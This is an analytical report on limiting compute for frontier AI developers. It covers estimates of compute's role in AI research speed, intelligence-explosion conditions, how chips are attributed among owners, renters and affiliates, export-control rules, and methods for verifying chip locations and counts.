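Published estimates of the exponent relating research speed to compute vary. Some forecasters use about 0.43 to 0.5, based partly on survey answers. At those values, a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 2.7 to 3.2 if labour stayed the same.

Spending patterns suggest a higher figure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75% of what AI companies spend on research, and take 0.67 as their central exponent. This assumes that companies divide their budgets well and buy in a competitive market, in which case they spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. If compute contributed more than its share, a company could do more research by hiring fewer people and renting more chips. At 0.67, a tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of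 4.7. But AI companies are growing so fast that they may not have reached the best mix, and a few suppliers dominate the chip market, so spending shares may not match the true exponents.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives compute an even larger role. Its assumptions imply an exponent between 0.52 and 0.88, which means a tenfold cut in compute would slow research by a factor of 3.3 to 7.6. METR describes these values as educated guesses. All of these exponents describe fairly small changes around today's mix of inputs, and nobody has tested whether they hold for a tenfold cut.

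The exponent also affects whether AI research can accelerate without more chips. Progress accelerates if *r*, the return on research effort, is above 1. To model growth in labour alone, with experiment compute fixed, Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by labour's exponent, about a third. This lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89, the figure Tadepalli gives, to 0.63. In this case, progress would accelerate only if the original *r* were above 3.

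Eth and Davidson adjust less for fixed hardware, lowering their range from about 1–4 to 0.5–2. They expect the lower end if progress depends on large experiments, and the higher end if developers can gain a lot from better prompts and better software around the model.

### Limits that slow the growth of compute

Some limits on total compute would let it grow, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. It measures an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. In this model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons, because slower compute growth means both smaller training runs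 and fewer new algorithms.

They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI systems that succeed half the time on month-long tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's research compute has been growing about 3.7-fold a year. The same model implies that if a limit held a company growing at that rate to one doubling a year, as in Plan A, time horizons would grow at roughly half their previous rate. But the model assumes that a software-driven explosion cannot happen, so it cannot show that such a limit would prevent one. If the model included labour, the predicted slowdown would be smaller, unless the company also hired people and deployed AI researchers more slowly.

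### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could see how far the companies replaced people with compute.

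When the measure is raw compute, the companies substituted heavily between compute and labour, and the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 2.58. This would make compute and labour strong substitutes, so a large AI workforce could make up for much of the compute lost to an aggregate limit.

But a given amount of compute may become less useful for research as models grow. A test that informed the design of GPT-2 might be of little use in designing a model a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts near-frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs near the size of its largest models a company could do with its research compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they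 couldn't easily replace the experiments with labour. This version estimates σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

One reason to prefer the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if only raw compute mattered. But there are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. For every company and year, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which suggests a very different division. The fraction wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, the estimate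 for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

The raw-compute version has a problem too, because it ignores better algorithms, which reduce the compute each experiment needs. Assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months lowers σ to about 0.89, which makes compute and labour mild complements.

A per-run limit would slow research mainly if developers need tests close to full size. In that case, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent them from learning how to build models that take 10^26 FLOP to train. The same limit would leave most research intact if small experiments can replace large ones.

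Even in the near-frontier case, a limit on single runs would mainly slow research on methods for models above the limit, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is at the frontier once nobody can train larger models. The developer with 100,000 H100s could do about 1,260 of these runs a year, compared with about four of the three-month runs it could do without the limit. Researchers studying permitted models could therefore do many more near-frontier experiments. A limit on total compute would not have this effect unless the developer chose to train smaller models.

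### Conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also work out when AI systems that can fully replace human researchers would cause explosive progress with fixed compute. Let A be the quality of algorithms, which also determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. It improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how the difficulty of finding ideas changes as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

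| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. If σ is above 1, the sum is 1.3, which is enough for an explosion, but under Cobb-Douglas it is only 0.9, which is not. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed team of human researchers.

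Neither these conditions nor Tadepalli's include the amount of compute. If the conditions hold, a limit on total compute could delay an explosion but not rule it out. If they don't hold, a burst of progress is still possible, and its maximum speed depends on the amount of compute.

### The case for acceleration on fixed compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than studies of other industries suggest. Economists' estimates for labour and physical capital imply a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that a value this low would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

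Forethought calculated the maximum speed research could reach with unlimited labour and today's compute. This table converts its results to values of σ and adds the effect of a tenfold cut in compute, which divides each maximum by ten. The calculation gives compute and labour equal weight, so the maximums would change if one of them matters more today.

| σ | Maximum speed with today's compute | Maximum speed with a tenth of it |
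|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 0.2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 0.67 or less, a tenfold cut in total compute would keep research slower than it is today, even with unlimited AI researchers. If σ is 0.87, research could still become ten times faster than it is today.

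Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and is sceptical of one below 30, so its preferred range for σ is roughly 0.83 to 1. An unlimited number of very able researchers could find bugs before running an experiment, choose better experiments, stop them early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing machine factory has fewer such opportunities. The economic studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, but AI could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

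A company could also reorganise its research to need fewer experiments. Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, possibly because firms need time to adapt their methods to a new mix of inputs. Forethought thinks AI researchers might adapt within days or weeks. Eth and Davidson suggest they might abandon machine learning for systems they design directly.

The evidence for such a low bottleneck is mostly judgement about what very capable researchers could do. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) models coding and research taste separately and gets a more mixed result. Faster coding helps less as compute for experiments runs short, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In some of its simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of automating AI research, while in others progress stalls until the developer gets more compute. According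 to METR, the model's median value of σ is about 0.87.

### Whether better algorithms supply more experiments

Forethought also argues that research is limited by the number of experiments, which can rise even if compute does not. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. The chips can also run more AI researchers, so experiments and research labor grow together. An explosion might then be possible even if σ is below 1.

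Sceptics reply that only experiments near the frontier are useful, and that a developer can't run more of these if it uses each improvement to make a more capable model of the same size. Eth and Davidson accept that this could happen. If the best model were a "GPT-12", experiments at the scale of GPT-3 might reveal little about how to improve it. A developer could avoid the problem for a while by keeping its models equally capable and reducing the compute they need, which would let it run a larger AI workforce.

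Forethought also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past decade, so the world can now do fewer near-frontier experiments. If the number of these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This argument is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from using a few older ideas in larger runs. Growth in the number of researchers could also have hidden a slowdown.

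Fixed compute may also make new ideas harder to find than the historical record suggests. In the past, each increase in scale gave researchers new problems, some of them easy to solve. Eth and Davidson warn that these easy problems would run out if scale stopped growing. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements most valuable at scale take the most compute to find, although Barnett estimated that finding the Transformer took very little.

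Forethought's author gives a 10 to 40% chance that developers could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Even on this view, compute would probably become a bottleneck eventually. Values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. A tenfold cut in total compute would lower output immediately at any of these values, but might leave enough compute for a long acceleration.

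### The time it takes to train a successor

A limit on total compute would also lengthen the training runs that turn better methods into better AI systems for doing research. Eth and Davidson consider a series of runs in which each takes a fixed fraction, k, of the previous run's time, because the developer uses some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. If the first run takes T months, even an endless series takes only T/(1 − k) months. If T is 2 and k is 0.75, the total is eight months.

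With a tenth of the chips, the first run would take 20 months instead of two, and the series would take 80 months if k stayed the same. The developer would probably avoid some of this delay by training a smaller model, improving its existing one or using a larger share of its chips for training. Each option would leave it with a weaker successor or less compute for experiments and AI researchers.

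### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms let researchers do more with each permitted chip-hour, so a limit on total compute becomes less restrictive even if nobody acquires another chip. How quickly this happens depends on whether the efficiency that matters is in training models or in running them. For running AI systems that do research, Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with estimates from training gives 2.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year for training, and METR assumes fivefold a year for both training and running models.

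After two years, 10,000 H100s could do the work of about 63,000 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 122,000 if it grows 3.5-fold and 250,000 if it grows fivefold. At these rates, the developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips would regain its original capacity in 1.4 to 2.5 years.

But these rates come from a period when companies were adding chips and researchers quickly, and a strict limit would slow the research that loosens it. If research effort stays constant while ideas get harder to find, a standard model of innovation gives

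efficiency after t years = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where efficiency starts at 1, g is its initial growth rate and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. METR puts β between 0.3 and 1. The next table uses 0.5, and 3.5-fold annual progress as the starting point, which makes g about 1.25.

| Progress under the limit | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|
| Continues at 3.5-fold a year | 1.8 years |
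| Starts at 3.5-fold a year, with constant research effort | 3.5 years |
| Starts at a 3.2 times lower rate, with constant research effort | 11 years |

Cobb-Douglas with equal weights on compute and labour gives the lower starting rate for a tenfold cut in compute that leaves labour unchanged. A limit therefore lasts longer if compute is a serious bottleneck for research. AI systems doing research would shorten all but the first of these times, because better algorithms would let the permitted chips run more of these systems, which would increase research effort. If this feedback is strong enough for a software-driven explosion, the limit would loosen faster and faster.

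A regulator could lower the limit to compensate. To offset 3.5-fold annual progress, it would have to take away 71% of the remaining chips every year, leaving the example developer with about 800 of its 10,000 H100s after two years. Companies would also have reasons to hide how fast their algorithms were improving. Eth and Davidson argue that measures based on compute would quickly become outdated in a software-driven explosion, and that governments would need to monitor companies' research progress and test the most powerful models they use internally.

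## Whose compute is it when chips are rented or held by affiliates?

A limit on total compute needs a rule for whose total each chip counts toward. This matters less for a per-run limit, since a run of 10^25 FLOP exceeds a limit of 10^24 FLOP whoever owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so either could be far over a cap on total compute if chips count toward the renter's total, but have almost no chips to count if they count toward the owner's.

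### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

Counting chips by user rather than owner changes the ranking. This table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of use at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, beside its estimates of ownership.

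| Developer | Used | Owned by the developer or its parent company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | About 5 million (Google) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | About 2.3 million (Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Most of what it used |

Google and Meta own more chips than their AI laboratories use because they also need them to recommend content and choose advertisements. Google rents out many more, including to Anthropic. If ownership were capped at one million H100-equivalents, Google and Meta would be over the limit and OpenAI would be far below it. If the cap applied to use instead, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would be over, and Meta's laboratory would be just under, at an estimated 996,000. The 90% interval for that estimate runs from 606,000 to 1.64 million,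 so a regulator could not enforce such a cap using outside estimates.

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cap on the chips they own would therefore leave them a very large market to rent from.

### The main contracts

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), an investors' newsletter article, adds up signed contracts for AI compute at face value, with totals of $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. The next table lists several of the largest contracts. Its OpenAI figures are from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in a Chinese news article, 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026). Most of its Anthropic figures come from the company's filings for a stock market listing,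 as summarised in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The SpaceX figure comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

| Developer | Supplier | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About $138 billion | |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2026 to 2033 |
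| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2026 to 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2026 to 2033 |

A regulator could not reliably work out from these sums how many chips a developer rents, because the price depends on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts contracts of three to six months at about $40 million a year per megawatt, and five-year contracts at $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A developer spending $1 billion a year could therefore rent about 25 megawatts on short contracts or up to about 100 on five-year ones. A rule based on spending, like the Michigan bill described earlier, could treat a short-term renter as four times as large as a long-term renter with the same capacity.

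### Four tests

The simplest rule would count each chip toward its legal owner's total, which regulators could check against sales records. But the owner may have nothing to do with AI research. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would exist only to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If a cap applied to each owner separately, financiers could get around it by splitting the chips among ten such companies.

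A second test assigns chips, including idle ones, to whoever can direct their use. This suits a limit meant to slow research, because a developer that controls chips can move them from serving customers to running experiments. The developer's total would leave out some chips that run its models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to reassign such chips to research. The drawback is that contracts often divide control. One company may have the right to reserve chips, another to take them back, and a third to decide which jobs run first.

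Counting actual use by the hour avoids arguments about who could have used a chip. Dean and Larsen would have companies log every workload's chip-hours, chip type, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also identify any AI agent that started the job. Idle chips are harder to attribute to a company. Dean and Larsen would estimate them separately, but a cap based only on hours used would let a developer keep a large reserve of idle chips.

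The last test assigns compute to whoever benefits from the results. It can cover research that a developer pays others to do, but the result may change even if no chips move. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of chips to run OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute, which would be over 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from this use until the companies renegotiated in April 2026, and has received none since. A test based on revenue would therefore have removed all these chips from OpenAI's total. Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to run its models and records all the revenue as its own, so the same test would count those chips as Anthropic's.

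### One cluster under each test

Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 H100s and leases them all to a joint venture. A developer owns 40% of the venture and an investment fund owns 60%. The developer has a contractual right to 80,000 of the chips. It uses 70% of the cluster's hours and leaves the rest of its reserved time idle. The venture controls the other 20,000 chips and sells time on them. A contract laboratory that tests training methods for the developer uses 15% of the cluster's hours, and unrelated customers use 5%.

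| Counted toward | Legal title | Power to direct use | Use by the hour | Benefit from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint venture | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer | 0 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 85,000 |
| Contract laboratory | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Other customers | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the cap is 75,000 chips, the developer complies under the legal title and hourly use tests but not under the other two. For a cap on chips held, power to direct use seems the best starting point, because the developer could start using its 10,000 idle chips at any time. Hourly use is better suited to a cap on FLOP per year, which limits the computation a developer actually does.

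### Chips counted twice or not at all

Each test counts every chip at most once, but governments may choose different tests. Suppose the cloud company's government counts chips by legal ownership and the government of everyone else in the example counts them by hourly use. The first records 100,000 chips and the second records 90,000, for a total of 190,000. If they swap tests, neither records any, because the cloud company uses none of its chips and the others own none.

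Chains of rental contracts make double counting more likely. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The smaller company, Microsoft and the final customer could all report the same chip. Researchers who track the industry avoid this by choosing one place to count. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented compute to the cloud company, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips by owner or operator and does not count tenants again. AIStockWire excludes $201 billion of data centre leases from its contract total because tenants often resell the capacity as cloud compute. These conventions give a sensible world total, but they don't show how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic can use.

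### Affiliates

Any of the four tests also needs a rule for related companies, or a developer could divide its chips among subsidiaries. California's SB 53 adds up revenue across a company and its affiliates. It defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, but sets no ownership percentage. If a chip cap used this definition, Google and Google DeepMind would share one total. Counted by title, that total would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, three times what Google DeepMind uses, but Google could not escape the cap by moving chips between divisions.

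US export controls offer a more precise line. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued an Affiliates Rule that extends restrictions on listed foreign companies to businesses in which they own 50% or more, individually or combined. BIS suspended the rule that November. The suspension now lasts until January 10, 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China.

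A fixed ownership threshold is easy to apply but gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In the example, the developer controls 80,000 chips directly and owns 40% of the joint venture, so a 50% rule would count none of the venture's 20,000 chips. If the developer raised its stake to 50%, all of them would count, bringing its total to 100,000. If two developers each owned half the venture, both would have to count all 20,000. A proportional rule avoids this double counting by assigning each owner a share of the chips equal to its stake. With a 40% stake, the developer would add 8,000 chips, for a total of 88,000. But a company could control a venture through special voting rights while owning only 10% of it, and would then count only a tenth of its chips.

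Minority investments create the opposite problem. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, while also supplying it, buying from it and competing with it. A rule that treated every large investor as an affiliate could put Anthropic and three of its rivals under a single cap.

### Headquarters and remote access

The existing rule that comes closest to limiting rented compute took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said when announcing it that it is meant to stop companies that cannot buy advanced US chips from renting them in third countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers overseas data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. It also applies when a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries,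 so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters need a licence to send chips to such a data centre, and both exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Framework and its national chip allocations.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which multiplied by eight bits gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a unified whole count together towards the threshold. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after it receives the chips, and centres that had already started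 doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

This rule depends on who rents the chips and who owns that customer, as an aggregate limit would have to. But the threshold applies to a data centre or linked group of data centres, not to everything one customer rents. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, 14,000 in total, without any site crossing the threshold, provided it was the only restricted customer at each. It could run separate small experiments this way, though a large training run would need links between the sites.

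The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Regulators therefore need to know how customers use the chips as well as who they are.

BIS attached these requirements to shipments of chips because US export law mainly covers goods, software and technology that change hands or cross borders, and renting time on a chip does not fit easily into those categories. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in September 2024 and its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would give the government explicit power to control remote access itself. Neither the bill nor the BIS rule would cap an American developer's compute.

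### Research done by someone else

A developer near its cap could pay another organisation to run experiments. The contract laboratory in the example can use 15,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, these chips could run a thousand experiments of 10^22 FLOP each in about 19 days. If the laboratory is independent, rules based on affiliation or hourly use would not count this compute toward the developer's total. Dean and Larsen consider external compute one of the two most worrying loopholes in their disclosure scheme, partly because a company can drift into using it without intending to deceive anyone. They suggest requiring companies to state explicitly that they are not using external compute in this way.

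A benefit test would close the loophole, but regulators would again have to trace where ideas go, which an aggregate limit otherwise makes unnecessary. If a university publishes a better training method, counting the university's compute against every developer that benefits would count the same compute many times. Counting it against the company that funded the work would discourage companies from supporting open research.

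A narrower rule could count outside compute toward a developer that pays for it, chooses the experiments or gets the results before publication. Several sponsors could split the chip-hours in proportion to what each paid. Developers could still use independent published research without it counting toward their caps, but the organisation that did the research would have its own cap.

Another gap arises when one developer's researchers use AI agents that run on a rival's chips. Under Dean and Larsen's categories, the rival would normally report this compute as serving customers, and the researchers' own company would have no chips to report for this work. An R&D allocation cap could therefore miss the work entirely, and two developers could both gain research capacity by buying agents from each other. A cap on all the chips each company controls would still count the compute once, toward the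 supplier's total, but the supplier could sell the agents' research labour to a company that had reached its own cap.

### Compute that changes hands quickly

Large amounts of compute can move between developers within months. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built for its own models. This was equal to a quarter of the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google can be cancelled on 90 days' notice after an initial period. OpenAI reportedly relies mostly on long contracts, so its total may be easier to track.

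A regulator that counted chips once a year could miss such changes. If it checked every December, a developer could rent 300,000 H100s from January to March and return them before the count. At 40% of top speed, those chips would do about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as 75,000 H100s running at the same speed all year.

Counting by the hour would include this burst, but the developer would still be within an annual cap equal to 100,000 chips running all year. It could finish a very large training run by the end of March instead of December and start using the new model for research nine months earlier. A monthly cap would prevent this, though it would be somewhat harder on companies whose need for compute varies through the year. The regulator could also cap how many chips a developer may use at once.

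### Cloud companies as the point of control

Cloud companies already measure customers' use to bill them, and they can cut off a customer that reaches its cap. Goemans and colleagues would add cloud governance, among other measures, to rules for models.

Cloud companies would first have to establish who their customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, including the owners of corporate accounts, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement drew on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Because the proposal covered only foreign customers, it would not have identified a domestic developer using several accounts.

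No single cloud company could enforce a cap on a large developer's total compute. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among several companies' clouds and different types of chip, so Amazon, one of its suppliers, sees only part of the total. A regulator would have to identify each developer the same way across all suppliers and add up the compute they report.

How much privacy customers lose depends on what suppliers must report. For a cap on total compute, suppliers could report the customer's identity, its owners and its chip-hours. An R&D allocation cap would also require information about the purpose of the work, which could expose unpublished research or users' conversations. A size threshold would exempt most customers. At $2 per H100-hour, renting 760 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, far more than most businesses or university groups would spend.

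Competition is a more serious concern, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI themselves. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn things about its business that would help them compete. If suppliers also had to police a cap, they would have a reason to demand more information from Anthropic and an excuse to refuse it compute in doubtful cases. Google would have to enforce the cap on its own laboratory as well as on a rival. It would be safer for suppliers to send usage data to the regulator and let the regulator decide when to cut a customer off.

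Existing contracts could also make a cap very expensive for developers. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion over the life of their contracts, whether or not it uses the capacity. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end these contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and can end parts of the Microsoft contract if capacity does not arrive. A legal limit on Anthropic's own use would meet neither condition, so unless the law changed the terms, Anthropic might have to pay for chips it was not allowed to use.

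If only cloud companies had to report, developers could avoid the system by moving to their own data centres. Meta and SpaceX already have them. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated sites that its partners will run, with payments of $125 billion over five years. The duty to report would therefore have to cover every operator of a large AI data centre, including those with no outside customers.

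## Which limit is easier to verify?

To verify a cap on chips, a regulator has to find the chips and establish who controls them. To verify a per-run limit, it also has to know what the chips computed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) similarly says that auditors must check both that the chips they can see did what the company reported and that the company isn't using other chips. Lifland argues that a rule requiring approval for training runs needs both checks, because a developer could otherwise do an unapproved run on chips the auditors don't know about.

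Failing to detect a few chips also matters more under a strict per-run limit than under a cap on total compute. If a developer with a cap of 10,000 chips hid 80 extra H100s, it would exceed the cap by only 0.8%. But at 40% of top speed, those 80 chips could do 10^24 FLOP in about a year, enough for a forbidden run if the per-run limit were 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is easier to enforce, since breaking it within a year would take about 8,000 hidden H100s.

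### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track, because so few factories make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could enter each chip's serial number, owner and location in a registry as it leaves the factory. Owners would then have to report every sale, move or disposal. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

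For chips already sold, investigators can start with customer and trade records. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Even smuggled chips can leave records, though these are often incomplete. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these.

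Electricity use also reveals large data centres. An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, roughly the average for an American home. The example developer's 100,000 chips would use about as much power as 100,000 homes, which is hard to hide, but a cluster of 16 chips would use only as much as 16 homes. Electricity records also don't show whether a data centre runs AI or something else.

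Even for large sites, the records are poor. In November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of every American data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, enough for about 770 H100s. The agency expects about 1,400 responses and says no existing source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency would publish only aggregate figures, so a chip regulator would need separate access to each site's data.

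Inspectors can check a declared site directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method that governments could use immediately, in which inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The main obstacle is access. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let rivals into military data centres, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location and capacity of a site could reveal strategic information.

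Remote checks could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows that whatever answered is no more than 100 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. A Georgetown University research centre estimates that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip.

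Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the example developer has. It relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce, so it would not work for H100s. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

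### The estimate that 98.5% of chips can be found

The most optimistic published estimate is that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* attributes this figure to the AI Futures Project, whose *Plan A* is a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The blog post is by a contributor to the scenario. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites, where each could inspect the other's. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

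Smuggling makes this estimate look hard to achieve. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. To leave only 1.5% of that total hidden, or 30,000 H100-equivalents, investigators would have to find about 95% of the smuggled chips, even if they found every chip that China had bought legally or made itself. China could help by declaring smuggled chips, and they may make up a smaller share of its compute by 2029. But public information would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's GPU clusters by computing power in early 2025, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

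According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage, because compute drives progress and the hidden project would have very little of it. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

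The estimate depends on how much the hidden project can learn from everyone else. Plan A makes all AI research public, so the project could copy any better method other researchers found. To limit this, the scenario relies more on additional chips than on better algorithms. If algorithms improved quickly anyway, the hidden project could become dangerous much sooner.

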